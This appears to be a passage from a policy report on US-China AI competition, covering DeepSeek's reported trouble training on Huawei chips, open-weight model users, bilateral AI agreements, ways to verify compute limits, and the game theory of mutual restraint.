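### DeepSeek and the Huawei chips

Official pressure may already have delayed one important Chinese model, DeepSeek's R2. *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei's chips* (Olcott and Wu, Financial Times, 14 August 2025) cites three unnamed people who said the authorities encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's after it released R1 in January. DeepSeek then had persistent technical problems training R2 on Ascend chips. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. According to the article, these problems were the main reason DeepSeek delayed the launch.

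The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* also reports, citing the Financial Times, that DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run even with Huawei engineers on site. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) gives much the same account. These articles don't corroborate each other, because their accounts come from the same three people.

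TechNode's *DeepSeek AI model faces delays amid US chip export restrictions* (2025) reports that in June The Information had blamed the delay on a shortage of Nvidia's H20 chips after the United States tightened its export controls. The Information also said Liang was dissatisfied with R2's performance. Both the shortage and the government pressure could have played a part, since a company short of Nvidia chips has its own reason to try Huawei's. Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government publicly confirmed the pressure, and "encouraged" could mean anything from a friendly suggestion to an order.

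A week after the Financial Times article, DeepSeek released V3.1, which it had tuned for Chinese chips (Goldman, 2025, *China's DeepSeek quietly releases an open-source rival to GPT-5*). Its next major model, V4, came out in April 2026, 15 months after R1. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) mentions "full support" from Huawei's chips. V4's technical report describes a method of splitting the model's work among many processors, which DeepSeek had checked on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware (*DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips*, 2026).

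Running a model on Huawei chips is easier than training one on them. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* concludes that DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reports that an unnamed American official said before the launch that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which China can't legally buy. Huawei says its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version. Reuters reporter Baptista notes that DeepSeek didn't say whether it had used Nvidia chips.

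The Financial Times account fits what happened later and is specific enough to be believable, but it doesn't establish how many months of delay the pressure caused. The chip shortage, Liang's dissatisfaction with R2, and ordinary research also account for some of the 15 months between R1 and V4. China also benefited from the delay, because Huawei now has a leading model that runs on its processors. DeepSeek lost some time to a national goal, and a developer under heavier state control might lose time this way repeatedly.

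### Two explanations for Chinese progress

Chinese developers are only about three months behind the best public American models by Raschka's measure, despite these rules. The Cairo Review attributes this partly to Beijing's restraint. The government has so many ways to influence a company that it doesn't need to take one over, and its policy documents emphasise pay, talent and support for private firms. On this view, developers can stay near the frontier even when the state steers them closely.

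Cheung and Wang add that Beijing supports open weights deliberately. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to a published model, and ministries and banks can run it offline without depending on a foreign supplier. But companies also have their own reasons to publish. A product director at Z.ai said that American customers wouldn't accept a Chinese company's online service, so Z.ai had to release its models openly to reach that market. And despite Beijing's support for open weights, Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, as ByteDance does with its Doubao models.

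The other explanation is that the best Chinese developers succeed because they are private and officials left them alone. DeepSeek developed inside a hedge fund, with a flat hierarchy and young researchers, and ChinaTalk reports that other Chinese laboratories have copied its management. After R1 made DeepSeek famous, the company came under enormous political pressure, and by late 2026 Moonshot had the best open-weight model. One would expect this sequence if official attention does harm, but it is one company's history, and Moonshot may just have had better ideas.

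A comparison within China is more informative, because the state-founded institutes and the private companies follow the same content rules and buy chips in the same restricted market. The private companies are ahead. The rules and the chip shortage can't easily explain that gap, so it is evidence that state ownership is a handicap, though differences in budget and mission may explain part of it. The private companies' success is also evidence against the idea that registration and content rules keep a developer from the frontier.

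The Cairo Review sees a danger that the Chinese state will gradually steer AI development too closely, causing researchers to leave or spend their time satisfying officials. This has not yet happened on a scale that shows in the models, but it would be slow and hard to see.

American chip controls are probably the tightest constraint on Chinese developers, so any comparison with the United States also has to allow for them. Liang said in May that China has 5% of America's compute and is two years behind because of it. Tadepalli's formula implies that a developer with a twentieth of its rival's research compute and equally good staff would advance at about a quarter of the speed. A three-month gap that isn't growing doesn't fit that prediction. Either copying makes up much of the difference, the formula fails when the compute gap is this large, or the leading Chinese companies have much better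 access to compute than the national figure suggests.

China's lag is therefore poor evidence of whether state control holds developers back. The chip shortage alone could cause the lag, and copying could keep it small even if state control does slow developers.

### Users of open-weight models

People who download a model are the least constrained group. Cheung and Wang explain that a developer can't recall published weights, and that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where the files go after others have modified them. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that users can adapt such a model for new purposes and train away its safeguards.

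People who download a model's weights still need hardware to run it. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even in a compressed format, which fills the memory of 13 H100 chips. In practice a user would rent two servers with eight chips each, for about $48 an hour if each chip rents for $3 an hour. That is too expensive for most hobbyists but cheap for a criminal group. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little for Chinese security because few people can run such models on a large scale. This is reassuring about mass use, but a group could attack a single hospital without running the model on a large scale.

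These users aren't competing to build the next model, because adapting someone else's is much cheaper than training a new one. Developers have built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, and none leads the frontier. But free models take customers from closed developers and limit what those developers can charge. They also weaken the safety case for restricting a closed model once an unrestricted one can do the same thing. Fable 5's safeguards don't protect anyone from an attacker who has an equally good open-weight model, though they may protect people in the months before one appears.

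Governments can still regulate the people and companies that use or modify published weights. In the EU, a company that modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of the original training compute generally takes on a developer's duties for the modified version. Hacking is a crime whatever software the hacker uses. The US government has less power over the weights themselves. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it excluded published weights, and the government rescinded it before companies had to comply.

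### What the United States and China have agreed

A limit that applies to all rivals could remove the disadvantage of acting alone. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. According to The Cairo Review, the idea of a dialogue on frontier AI came up at the May 2026 summit in Beijing, mostly because of Anthropic's Mythos. In September the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

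Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said AI should stay "always under human control". According to Voice of America, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this.

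None of these agreements limits how fast a developer improves its models. The two countries have announced no common safety tests, training caps or inspections. The Cairo Review had predicted roughly this outcome, with the countries setting up a channel for incidents while the main race continued. In its view, Washington fears that cooperating on safety will give away technology, while Beijing fears that safety rules are a way to hold China back. China could easily see a freeze at current levels as one such rule, since it would preserve the American lead.

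### Checking compliance

A limit on releases would be the easiest to check, because anyone can see which models are on sale. Checking a limit on development would require each government to know what happens inside the other's data centres.

Large, quick training runs are hard to hide. By the earlier estimate, 10²⁶ operations take 70 million chip-hours, so 100,000 H100 chips would need about a month and roughly 140 megawatts, as much power as a small city uses. Satellites can spot a site like that. A site with 10,000 chips would be much easier to conceal, and it could do the same work in under ten months with about 14 megawatts. Cheating also gets easier every year because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result.

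Besides looking for buildings, inspectors could check what the chips inside them are training. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would hand over a record of its training run, and inspectors would check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips match it. The method depends on knowing where most of the chips are, so smuggled chips are a problem for an agreement as well as for export controls. A limit on using AI for AI research would be even harder to check, because from outside, a chip running experiments looks much like one serving customers.

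Secrecy is another obstacle to a common standard. The American tests for pre-release review are classified, and Chinese officials can't adopt or trust tests they aren't allowed to see. The Cairo Review calls the classification unwise if that is the aim.

### Whether restraint invites restraint

People who favour slowing down argue that restraint by one country makes restraint by the other easier. If the United States stops racing, Chinese officials who want caution no longer have to rebut the claim that caution means losing. The Chinese government also has its own reasons for caution. Its commerce ministry justified the October draft partly by the danger of AI that writes and modifies malicious software on its own. An American slowdown would also somewhat slow Chinese developers who learn from American models, even without an agreement.

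The counterargument is that a lasting American slowdown would let China catch up if China didn't slow down too.

Which of these is right depends on what each government wants most. Suppose each values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, a race between both at 1 and holding back alone at 0. A government then does better by holding back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Promises and inspections can help by raising that probability. But if racing alone is worth 4, a government does better by racing whatever the other does, and only a penalty for cheating would change that.

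In arms control, rivals have sometimes matched a country's restraint and sometimes not. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, which helped bring about the 1972 treaty banning them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, and the treaty did not provide for inspections that might have detected this.

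A short, reversible step limits the loss if the other side doesn't respond. If American developers paused for a month, they would lose at most about a month of their lead, and they could resume if Chinese developers carried on as before. But Washington might have trouble telling whether Chinese developers had done so, because it could see only what they released.
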